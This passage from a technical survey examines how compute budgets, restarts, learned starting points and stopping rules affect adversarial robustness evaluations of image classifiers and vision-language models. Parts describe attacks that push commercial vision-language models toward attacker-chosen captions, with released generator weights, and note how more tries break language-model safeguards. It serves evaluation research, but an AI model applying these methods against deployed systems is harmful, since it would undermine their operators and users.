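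SPARK takes the source image and the target's numbers as input. It starts from uniform noise and improves it in four passes through the same network. Each pass adds a correction to an unbounded version of the perturbation, and a squashing function then brings every pixel change within ε. Training used 50,400 image pairs.

Shahgir and colleagues tested three gradient attacks with 300 steps each at ε = 16/255. An attack counted as a success if a language model gave the hidden model's captions of the changed image and the target a similarity score of at least 0.5 out of 1. These are average success rates over six open models:

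| Attack | Random start | SPARK start | Gain (points) | Gain on unseen classes | Gain on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% | 11.4 | 13.1 | 9.3 |
| MAttack-v2 | 50.5% | 65.8% | 15.3 | 14.8 | 14.7 |

The gain for PRAFAttack best isolates the effect of the starting point, because SPARK's training used the same loss. For the other two attacks, the gain from a SPARK start also reflects the stronger loss used to train SPARK. SPARK's perturbations succeeded on 53.4% of pairs before any gradient step, more than either of those attacks achieved in 300 steps from a random start.

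With a SPARK start, PRAFAttack reached a 63.4% success rate in 50 steps, more than it achieved in 300 steps from a random start. The advantage shrank from 7.4 points to 3.4 by 600 steps, when the success rates were 70.2% with SPARK and 66.8% without it. But 600 steps from a random start still did not match 300 steps from a SPARK start.

SPARK also helped a stronger version of PRAFAttack that uses five encoders, although SPARK was trained with only three. Average success against GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rose from 48.8% to 53.2%. The measured gain depends partly on the judge. On the six open models, the five-encoder attack gained 3.7 points with the original judge and 2.9 with a more lenient one.

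None of these comparisons includes the computation used to train SPARK, which was 13.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, equal to about 230,000 runs of the three-encoder attack. For the five-encoder attack, 100 steps with SPARK do about as well as 300 without it, and Shahgir and colleagues estimate that the saving offsets the training after about 22,000 images. The three-encoder attack needs much less computation, so shortening each run saves less. By the same arithmetic, cutting it from 300 steps to 50 offsets the training only after about 278,000 images. An evaluator with 1,000 test images could instead use the training computation for 230 random restarts per image. Anyone who uses the weights that the team has released can skip the training.

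The generator's success also depends on the perturbation limit it was trained for. Shahgir and colleagues shrank or clipped the output of the generator trained at 16/255 to fit a limit of 8/255. Without a gradient attack, these perturbations succeeded on at most 5.3% of pairs, compared with 22.1% for a generator trained at 8/255. Starting PRAFAttack from the retrained generator's output instead of a random point raised its success rate at 300 steps from 22.5% to 25.4%. Doubling the steps from a random start gave 25.0%, so at this limit the learned start helped about as much as 300 more steps. An evaluator who wants results at several limits may have to train a generator for each.

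### Starts built from the image itself

Many label-only attacks search for a direction in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, and measure how far the image has to move before its predicted class changes. They usually begin with random noise, another image, or a direction that raises every pixel value. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead construct the first direction from the frequencies in the image, which requires neither a surrogate model nor training.

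One attack divides the image into small square blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, as JPEG compression does. It measures how much the strength of each pattern varies between blocks, draws random noise with the same variation, and converts the noise back to pixels. The starting direction keeps only the sign of each pixel's change, and computing it requires no queries.

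Photographs vary most in their coarse patterns, so neighbouring pixels in the starting direction tend to change together. Classifiers may also be most sensitive to coarse patterns, which would make the direction agree with the gradient more often than chance. The evidence is uneven. In the brightness channel, the correlation between how much a pattern varies across images and how sensitive the model is to it was 0.81 for a vision transformer but only 0.03 for a ResNet-50, though the ResNet's correlations were above 0.9 in both colour channels.

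Even slight agreement with the gradient can help a great deal. Suppose the noise and the gradient are both Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.1 at each pixel value. Their signs then agree at only 53% of pixel values, but agreement is more common where the gradient is large. In a linear model, the corner of the ℓ∞ ball given by the signs of the noise therefore produces about 10% of the best possible shift in the loss. A random corner typically produces 0.32% for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

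On ResNet-50, the median distance to a misclassified image was 0.069 along the frequency-based direction and 0.318 along uniform noise, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The main tests limited the distance to 0.05, so most images still needed a search after the start.

The benefit of the start depended heavily on that search. The older method flips the signs of the direction in fixed segments of the image. The new one groups pixels according to the patches in the starting direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried both with several starts on 200 images, allowing 500 queries each, and recorded these success rates:

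| Start | Vision transformer, older search | Vision transformer, new search | Robust network, older search | Robust network, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Uniform noise | 62.5% | 72.0% | 18.0% | 43.5% |
| Another image | 76.5% | 76.0% | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| Every pixel value raised | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Frequency-based | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
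| Frequency- or colour-based, whichever is closer | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

With the older search, the frequency-based start was no better than raising every pixel value on the vision transformer, and it was 16.5 points worse on the robust network. It beat the simple start only when the search used its patches. A short distance to the first misclassified image is therefore a poor guide to how well a start will work with a different search. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, since each image counts for half a point.

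The complete attack helped most when few queries were allowed. Against ResNet-50 it succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for the strongest earlier attack. At 1,000 queries the figures were 97.5% and 93.5%, and at 5,000 both attacks succeeded on every image.

### When informed starts lead to the same region

A method can find a good starting point without producing a varied set of them. *PrivMark* (2026) changes photographs slightly to stop vision-language models from revealing private information, and uses a trained generator to choose where PGD begins. The generator takes each image as input, but its outputs were nearly the same for all of them, with 93.6% of their energy along a single shared direction. These starts still helped, since starting from the unchanged image with the same amount of computation lowered two measures of success by 4 to 8 points. The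 paper concludes that one fixed perturbation for all images would probably provide most of the benefit, but restarting from that perturbation would only repeat the first run.

Black-box searches can run into a similar problem. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* tested versions of its attacks that used only surrogate gradients and no random directions. Raising the query budget barely changed their success rates.

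*Diversity can be Transferred* isolates the effect of variety more directly. In one test, the Boundary Attack used surrogate directions that always raised the score of one wrong class and lowered that of the true class, as in a targeted attack. After 1,000 queries, these directions did about as well as ODS, with a median distance of 7.65 compared with 7.57. But the narrower directions soon stopped producing improvements, and after 10,000 queries their median distance was 2.01, compared with 0.57 for ODS.

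When ODS used surrogates trained on unrelated classes, SimBA succeeded slightly less often in targeted attacks than it did with its original wave patterns (94.7% against 97.0%). Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the surrogate directions cover only part of the space and can leave the search in a poor local optimum. They suggest switching temporarily to random directions when the search stalls.

These results make it important to compare one informed start with many random ones using equal compute, but the main experiments here did not make that comparison. Liu and colleagues gave learned and uniform directions five restarts each. Shahgir and colleagues compared one SPARK start with one random start. *PrivMark* used the unchanged image as its baseline, and restarting from that point adds no variety.

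A run of 600 steps from a SPARK start succeeded on 70.2% of pairs. Two runs of 300 steps from random starts would take about as much computation. The first succeeds on 61.6% of pairs, so to match SPARK, the second would have to succeed on about 22% of the pairs that the first missed. It would succeed on 61.6% of those if every pair had the same chance of success, and on none if each pair always gave the same result, so the true figure could be above or below 22%. A fair test would also submit each SPARK image twice, because the hidden models choose their words partly at random and a second attempt can succeed by luck.

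### Starting text and seeds in tests of language models

Measurements of language models can vary for similar reasons. Some attacks begin with a piece of text and change it step by step, so a team that starts from a different text or random seed may get a different success rate for the same model. The rate also depends on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues estimate from their fits that ten times as many tries would break between 29% and 96% of the requests that had survived so far. Those tries were random variations of a request, so the range may not apply to attacks that search from a chosen text. Two published success rates are hard to compare unless both are reported with the numbers of starting texts, seeds and tries used.

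## Dividing a compute budget between steps, restarts and images

Every restart uses computation that could instead make the runs longer or add more test images. With N images, K steps per run and R restarts, an attack takes at most:

gradient evaluations = N · K · R

It takes fewer if it stops working on an image after the first success. If one run breaks image i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of runs on that image is:

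expected runs = (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^R) / pᵢ

An image with p = 0 takes all R runs. The earlier example of 1,000 test images shows how much this saves. With 100 restarts, an evaluator who never stops early needs 100,000 runs. Dropping each image once it breaks gives these averages:

| Images | Runs per image | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 550 with p = 0 | 100 | 55,000 |
| 400 with p = 0.9 | 1.1 | 444 |
| 50 with p = 0.02 | 43.4 | 2,168 |
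| All 1,000 | 57.6 | about 57,600 |

About 95% of the remaining runs go to images that the attack can never break. The 50 hard images are the only reason to go beyond the first few restarts, and they get less than 4% of the runs. Later restarts also need more runs for each image they break, from about 17 at the second restart to about 720 at the eleventh and about 4,100 at the hundredth.

For a classifier without randomness, dropping broken images introduces no bias, because one adversarial example is enough to count an image as broken. But Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries never checks for success during a run. On the robust models they tested, the median broken image needed only two or three steps, so almost all of a 1,000-step run without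 this check is wasted on such an image.

### The size of published budgets

The evaluations described so far differ in cost by a factor of more than 1,000:

| Evaluation | Steps × restarts | Gradient evaluations per surviving image |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40 × 20 | 800 |
| Mosbach's test of the pre-trained network | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 |
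| Gowal and colleagues, MNIST | 1,000 × 1,800 | 1,800,000 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST | 200 × 10,000 | 2,000,000 |

Black-box searches can be just as long. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* cites an evaluation that ran Square Attack 50 times with 20,000 queries per run, or a million queries per image. Each query is only a forward pass, so it takes less compute than a gradient evaluation.

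About 8,800 of the 10,000 MNIST images survived the 1,000 × 1,800 attack, which therefore took nearly 16 billion gradient evaluations. That is feasible only because the network is tiny. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* recorded 41 GPU-hours for about 2,000 gradient evaluations per image on 994 images and each of 42 image models, or roughly 2 milliseconds per evaluation. At that speed, the 1,000 × 1,800 attack would take an hour per surviving image, and 1,000 such images would take one GPU six weeks.

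### When further steps repeat earlier ones

A PGD run with a fixed step size can reach a state where more steps are useless. Suppose the step is 2/255 and the loss is highest when a certain pixel value changes by 5/255. When the change is 4/255, increasing it would raise the loss, so the run steps to 6/255. There, decreasing it would raise the loss, so the run steps back to 4/255. If the other pixel values have settled too, the run alternates between two points forever.

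The same thing happens whenever a run returns to an earlier point. Without randomness or momentum, the next step depends only on the current point, so the run will repeat the steps it took last time. Those points didn't fool the model the first time, so they won't when the run repeats them. Returns are common because a fixed step size limits the run to few positions. With ε = 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a run that starts at the unchanged image can change most pixel values by only nine different amounts.

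Doldo and colleagues found that runs often got stuck like this at the boundary of the ball, probably because they were moving toward a peak outside it. On Carmon and colleagues' network, one run began alternating between two points after 845 steps, and another began cycling through four points after 934.

Their method ends a run at the first repeated perturbation. To avoid storing every perturbation, it stores a randomly weighted sum of each one's pixel changes and checks whether that sum has occurred before. Two different perturbations could in principle have the same sum, which would end the run too early.

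The team tested 12 robust models with up to 1,000 steps per image and a step size of ε/4. Measured robust accuracy was the same with and without detection on all 12, to the two decimals reported. The savings ranged from 1.7% to 96.4% of the steps, compared with a version of PGD that already stopped at the first success. These are six of the results, with network names as RobustBench gives them:

| Network | Dataset | Robust accuracy, both methods | Steps without detection (millions) | Steps with detection (millions) | Saving |
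|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.11 | 2.68 | 90.8% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.56 | 16.07 | 41.7% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 6.21 | 3.37 | 45.8% |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 5.97 | 0.22 | 96.4% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 4.83 | 0.18 | 96.2% |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.53 | 4.45 | 1.7% |

The saving depends on how soon the runs repeat. For images that survived, the average run ended after 35 steps on R18_ddpm, 542 on Carmon2019 and 983 on Improving_edm. The check takes some time, so it cut the running time on Carmon2019 by 35%, less than the saving in steps, and made the attack on Improving_edm about 2% slower.

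The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that use momentum or shrink their steps, such as APGD and the Adam settings that Gowal and colleagues prefer, because their next step depends on more than the current point. Since the method matches PGD exactly, it also misses every adversarial example that PGD misses. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracies differed by up to 7 points from those that RobustBench reports with AutoAttack.

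The main experiments used one run per image, starting from the unchanged image, so they don't measure the effect of restarts. A smaller test on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models compared restarts with a single run of up to 500 steps. With restarts, the attack jumped to a new random start whenever a run began to repeat, until it had used 500 steps on the image.

On four models, the runs usually repeated after about 40 steps, so the attack probably made around a dozen runs per surviving image. It took 11 to 14 times as many steps on those images, and accuracy fell by 0.25 to 0.34 points. On two other models, few runs repeated within 500 steps, so few images can have received a second start, and accuracy rose by 0.01 and 0.03 points. Doldo and colleagues call the gains marginal. The gains on the first four models are close to the lower end of the range in older experiments, where a tenfold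 increase in restarts brought gains of 0.3 to 2 points.

The APGD results in the same test look wrong, which casts doubt on the wide margin by which plain PGD seems to beat APGD on several models. On Carmon and colleagues' network, APGD left accuracy at 69.35%, whereas Croce and Hein had reached 60.64% with five APGD restarts and the DLR loss. Doldo and colleagues used cross-entropy instead, but they say the choice of loss made only a marginal difference, so by their account it can't explain a gap of almost 9 points.

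Cycle detection is most useful to an evaluator who plans to restart anyway. It ends each run once further steps would find nothing new, and the steps it saves can be used for new starts.

### Longer runs or more of them

For attacks without such a signal, the evaluator has to choose K, the number of steps per run. A budget of B gradient evaluations per image allows B/K runs. If a run of K steps succeeds with a small probability p(K), the chance that at least one run succeeds is roughly B · p(K)/K, so doubling the length of each run helps only if it more than doubles p.

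A budget of 2,000 gradient evaluations allows twenty runs of 100 steps or ten runs of 200. If each 100-step run has probability p = 0.01 of breaking an image, the twenty runs break it 18% of the time. The ten longer runs break it 14% of the time if p rises to 0.015 at 200 steps, and 26% of the time if p rises to 0.03. An image that no 100-step run can break needs longer runs, however many restarts the budget allows. The best K therefore differs between images, which is one reason the older experiments disagree about whether steps or restarts matter more.

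Gowal and colleagues say that the right balance is unclear when compute is limited. As a rule of thumb, they tune the optimizer, loss and step size with one restart, then add as many more as the compute allows. They usually start with the margin loss and the Adam optimizer, using a step size of 0.1 that falls tenfold halfway through the run and again after three quarters. The common default, sign steps of ε/10 with cross-entropy, was never the best choice on any dataset or model they had tested over the previous year.

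Tuning first makes sense because a bad step size weakens every later restart. But tuning with one restart favors settings that often succeed from a typical start, while an evaluator who plans 100 restarts needs settings that fail on different images from one run to the next. ODI, for example, can do worse than uniform noise on the first restart and better after several, so single-restart tuning could reject it. It is safer to tune with one restart, keep the best two or three settings, and compare those again with five or ten restarts each on a few hundred images. Tuning on the test images does no harm because an adversarial example is valid however the evaluator found it.

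How much extra compute helps also depends on the norm. Scionis and colleagues tripled the budget of their attack mixtures from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image. On the 13 models they had not used to design the mixtures, measured robust accuracy fell by an average of 0.1 points in the ℓ∞ tests and 1.5 points in the ℓ1 tests. They suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are already near their limit because researchers have worked on that norm the most. The budgets exclude the compute used to design the mixtures, which required running every attack in the pool on the other 17 models.

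### Giving up on hard images

Most runs go to images that never break, so an evaluator could save far more by recognizing those images early. Liu and colleagues built a rule for this into A³, their adaptive attack. Before each restart, the attack sorts the surviving images by margin loss and skips those with the lowest values. It skips none in the first run, 10% in the second, 20% in the third, and eventually 97%. Runs on the remaining images grow from 25 steps to 50.

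The rule uses the loss to predict which images will break. Liu and colleagues tested this on five defences by attacking every image for 2,000 steps and then checking where the broken ones had ranked by loss earlier in the attack. After 100 steps, an image that would eventually break could rank anywhere in the top 60%. Later in the attack, such images were in the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. Because the loss is a weak guide early on, it makes sense to skip only a few images at first.

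With 500 steps allowed per image, adding the rule to ODI with learned directions lowered accuracy by another 0.08 to 0.14 percentage points on three ordinary robust models and by 1.17 points on a model trained with feature scattering. On Carmon and colleagues' network, the complete A³ attack lowered accuracy slightly further than AutoAttack did, using 2.0 million backward passes instead of 11.7 million.

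Skipped images count as robust, so skipping an image that more restarts would have broken raises the reported robust accuracy. The rule is most likely to make this mistake on images that need many restarts. In the histograms of Mosbach and colleagues, for example, only a rare start reached a high loss. The attack would drop an image like that after two or three low-loss runs, before it tried a good start. An evaluator can check for this by running the full number of restarts on a random sample of the skipped images.

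Stopping the whole attack when restarts seem to have no effect causes a similar bias. Suppose an evaluator using the 1,000-image test set stops after the first restart that breaks no new images. The attack then has about a 73% chance of ending by the sixth restart, when expected accuracy is still above 59% and the true value is 55%. This rule stops the attack earlier on smaller test sets. Fixing R in advance avoids the problem.

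### Testing on fewer images

Using a tenth of the images cuts the cost by 90%, and the error this causes is easy to calculate. For a measured accuracy a on N randomly chosen images, the 95% margin is about:

margin = 1.96 · √( a(1 − a) / N )

| Images | Largest 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |

Testing on a random subset of images adds random error, which can make a model look better or worse than it is, whereas using too few restarts biases the measured accuracy upward by an unknown amount. In the running example, 10,000 images with 10 restarts take about 64,000 runs, and 1,000 images with 100 restarts take about 57,600. The larger test set gives an expected accuracy of 59.1%, which is 4.1 points too high, with a margin of error of 1 point. The smaller set gives 55.7%, which is 0.7 points too high, with a margin of 3.1 points.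 More restarts are therefore the better choice for this model. For a network like Carmon and colleagues', where accuracy fell by only 0.4 points between 2 and 20 restarts, more images would probably be better.

A subset of images gives a more precise estimate of the effect of restarts than of accuracy itself, because accuracy before and after the extra restarts is measured on the same images. If additional restarts break 10 more of 1,000 images, accuracy falls by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

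An evaluator can also split the work into two stages, running 10 restarts on all 10,000 images and then another 90 on 500 randomly chosen survivors. In the example, about 5.8% of those 500 would break. Lowering the first-stage accuracy of 59.1% by that proportion gives 55.7%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. This matches the result of 100 restarts on every image but takes about 107,000 runs, less than a fifth as many.

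Some recent work reduces both the number of images and the number of steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images and 40 steps per run instead of AutoAttack's usual 100, which reduces the compute for each gradient attack by about 90%. It also left out FAB. The paper justifies the shorter runs by arguing that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and that more steps add little on robust ones. The step counts of Doldo and colleagues support the first claim, but whether the second holds depends on the model. The sampling margin of 2 points doesn't include any error from shortening the runs.

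### Saving computation within each step

Successive steps of a PGD run put almost the same image through the network. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) uses this similarity to reduce the computation in each step. Its attack, Spiking-PGD, measures the relative change in each layer's input since the last step. If the change is below a threshold, the layer reuses its previous output. Otherwise, it calculates a new one.

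A stored output no longer depends on the current image, so reusing it gives the attack a gradient of zero. Spiking-PGD works around this by passing the gradient that arrives at the stored output back through the layer as though the layer had just calculated that output. Without this correction, the attack was much weaker when the compute budget was small.

Hou and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using 20-step PGD as the reference. With the same amount of computation, it lowered accuracy more than PGD run for fewer steps, especially when the compute budget was small. Raising the threshold saved more computation but weakened the attack. The method worked better at smaller values of ε, where the layers' inputs change less.

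Hou and colleagues measure computation by the share of full calculations that the attack performs, not by running time, so the real saving on a GPU may be smaller. The gradients are also approximate, so some runs will fail where an exact attack would have succeeded, which biases measured accuracy upward. An evaluator should confirm every success with an ordinary forward pass, because a prediction based on stored outputs could be wrong. Hou and colleagues didn't test whether the saved computation would be more useful for additional restarts.

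### Comparisons between defences

Two identical models can look very different if evaluators attack one harder than the other. In the 1,000-image example, if a paper tested its own defence with one restart and compared it with a published 100-restart result for an identical model, it would report an improvement of about 8 points.

Using the published figure is still better than ignoring it. When later attacks have lowered a defence's accuracy, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to compare new work with the lower number. But an older defence has often faced years of attacks by several groups, while a new one has faced only its authors' own. Running the same attack on both models, with the same images, removes the new defence's advantage.

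Attacking every model with the same budget doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because a weak attack can miss far more adversarial examples on one model than on another. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* compared 10-step and 200-step runs on 42 pre-trained image models, with the same number of restarts for both. With the longer attack, the share of correctly classified images that survived fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Seventeen of the 42 models lost at least 20 points. Accuracy under the short attack was almost uncorrelated with the size of the drop (rank correlation −0.006).

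Other measurements from the short attack did predict the later loss of accuracy. For each image, the researchers measured how much further ten steps reduced the true class's lead than a single step did, and divided this by the largest reduction a linear model would predict. Each model's median ratio had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss of accuracy. If there were only enough compute to run the long attack on 11 models, choosing those with the highest median ratios would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing the models with the highest accuracy would find five, about as many as choosing at random.

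The rule lets an evaluator test every model with little compute and run the more compute-intensive attack only on the results most likely to be wrong. The study varied steps but not restarts, and most of its models had ordinary training, so falls of this size are unlikely on adversarially trained networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses the same reduced settings for every model, so its comparison is consistent, but the missing steps could still affect some models more than others.

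Unequal budgets can save work. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 queries per image and comparing it with an established one that has already faced 12,000. If the new defence already has lower accuracy, the evaluator can reject it, because more queries cannot raise its measured accuracy. In their example, this saves two thirds of the queries. For the comparison to hold, the larger attack must include the smaller one, and both models must face the same images. Even then, the result only predicts how the models would rank under the full 12,000-query attack. The established defence's measured accuracy is also an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and a different attack might lower it below the new defence's.

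All these checks take more compute on large models, because each gradient evaluation takes more while the number of evaluations stays the same. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* gives two examples of how researchers respond. *Battle of the Backbones*, a 2023 comparison of pre-trained image models, used 20-step PGD on ImageNet. The paper on Robust CLIP, an image encoder for models that handle both images and text, tested robustness on 1,000 samples per dataset. For its largest system, with 13 billion parameters, it reported only accuracy without an attack, because attacking that system would have taken too much compute.

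Restarts are easy to cut when compute is limited, because a single run on every image still produces a complete table of results. The table doesn't show what the omitted runs would have found.

### What to report

A reader can judge a robust accuracy figure only if the evaluator states how hard the attack tried. For the running example, a full description might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting points | Uniform in the ℓ∞ ball, clipped to valid pixel values |
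| Steps and step size | 100 steps of 2/255 |
| Loss and update rule | Margin loss, sign of the gradient |
| Restarts | 100, fixed in advance |
| Stopping rule | Stop on an image at its first success |
| Images | 1,000, drawn at random and the same for every model |
| Accuracy after 1, 10 and 100 restarts | 63.9%, 59.1%, 55.7% |
| 95% sampling margin | ±3.1 points |

An attack with a learned starting point, such as SPARK, should also state the training cost.

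Carlini and colleagues recommend much of this in their guidelines. They want evaluators to report every attack setting, especially the number of steps, and how they chose it. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps for at least a few inputs, and checking that doubling the steps doesn't make the attack succeed more often. They expect white-box attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 steps on CIFAR-10 or 1,000 on ImageNet. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

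The guidelines are less demanding about restarts. They recommend starting from a random point at least once to confirm that it makes no significant difference, and mention that earlier work found at least ten starting points effective. If ten restarts all fail on an image, the per-restart success probability could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The guidelines don't suggest plotting accuracy against restarts or doubling R, though the argument for doubling K applies equally well to R. They also warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some very strong defences don't meet every item on it.

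A good recent example is *QShield* (2026), which tests classifiers that combine ordinary neural networks with quantum circuits. It lists its settings in a table with a reason for each. Its stronger tests use 100 steps, and some attacks have three or five restarts to check whether the worst case has converged. These tests use 500 images per dataset, which gives a sampling margin of at most 4.4 percentage points, and every comparison uses the same images. Because some of the models are random, the paper also states how many times it runs each image through the model.

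Three restarts give only a few points on a curve of surviving images against restarts. An evaluator who runs more can plot a fuller curve without extra attack runs by recording the restart on which each image first broke and counting how many images were still unbroken after each restart.
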